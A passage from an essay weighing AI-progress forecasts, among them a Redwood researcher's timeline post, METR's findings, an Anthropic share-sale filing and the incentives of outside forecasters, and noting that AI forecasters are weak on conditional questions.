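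Redwood Research's cautious forecast may have been no more accurate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that fully automating AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that broke existing trends. He expected far less acceleration in 2026 than METR found. The company, which had shares to sell, was probably too optimistic, but an independent critic seems to have been too pessimistic, so simply assuming the opposite of what insiders say would be a mistake.

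According to Cotra, Anthropic said in the document it had to file before selling shares that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. This statement deserves more weight than an interview because misleading investors in such a filing is illegal. But lawyers encourage companies to list every risk they can think of, so it is not a firm forecast.

Outside forecasters have reasons other than share ownership to favour particular predictions. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to pause AI development, and an early date makes its case more urgent. Some sceptics have built their careers on doubting such forecasts. These motives don't show that a forecast is wrong, but they make people slower to notice evidence against it.

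Forecasts by AI systems might one day provide a check on all of these predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. A year ago, though, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Forecasts of a singularity are nearly always conditional, and they look years ahead to an event with no precedent. Nobody has yet shown that AI systems can answer such questions better than people can.
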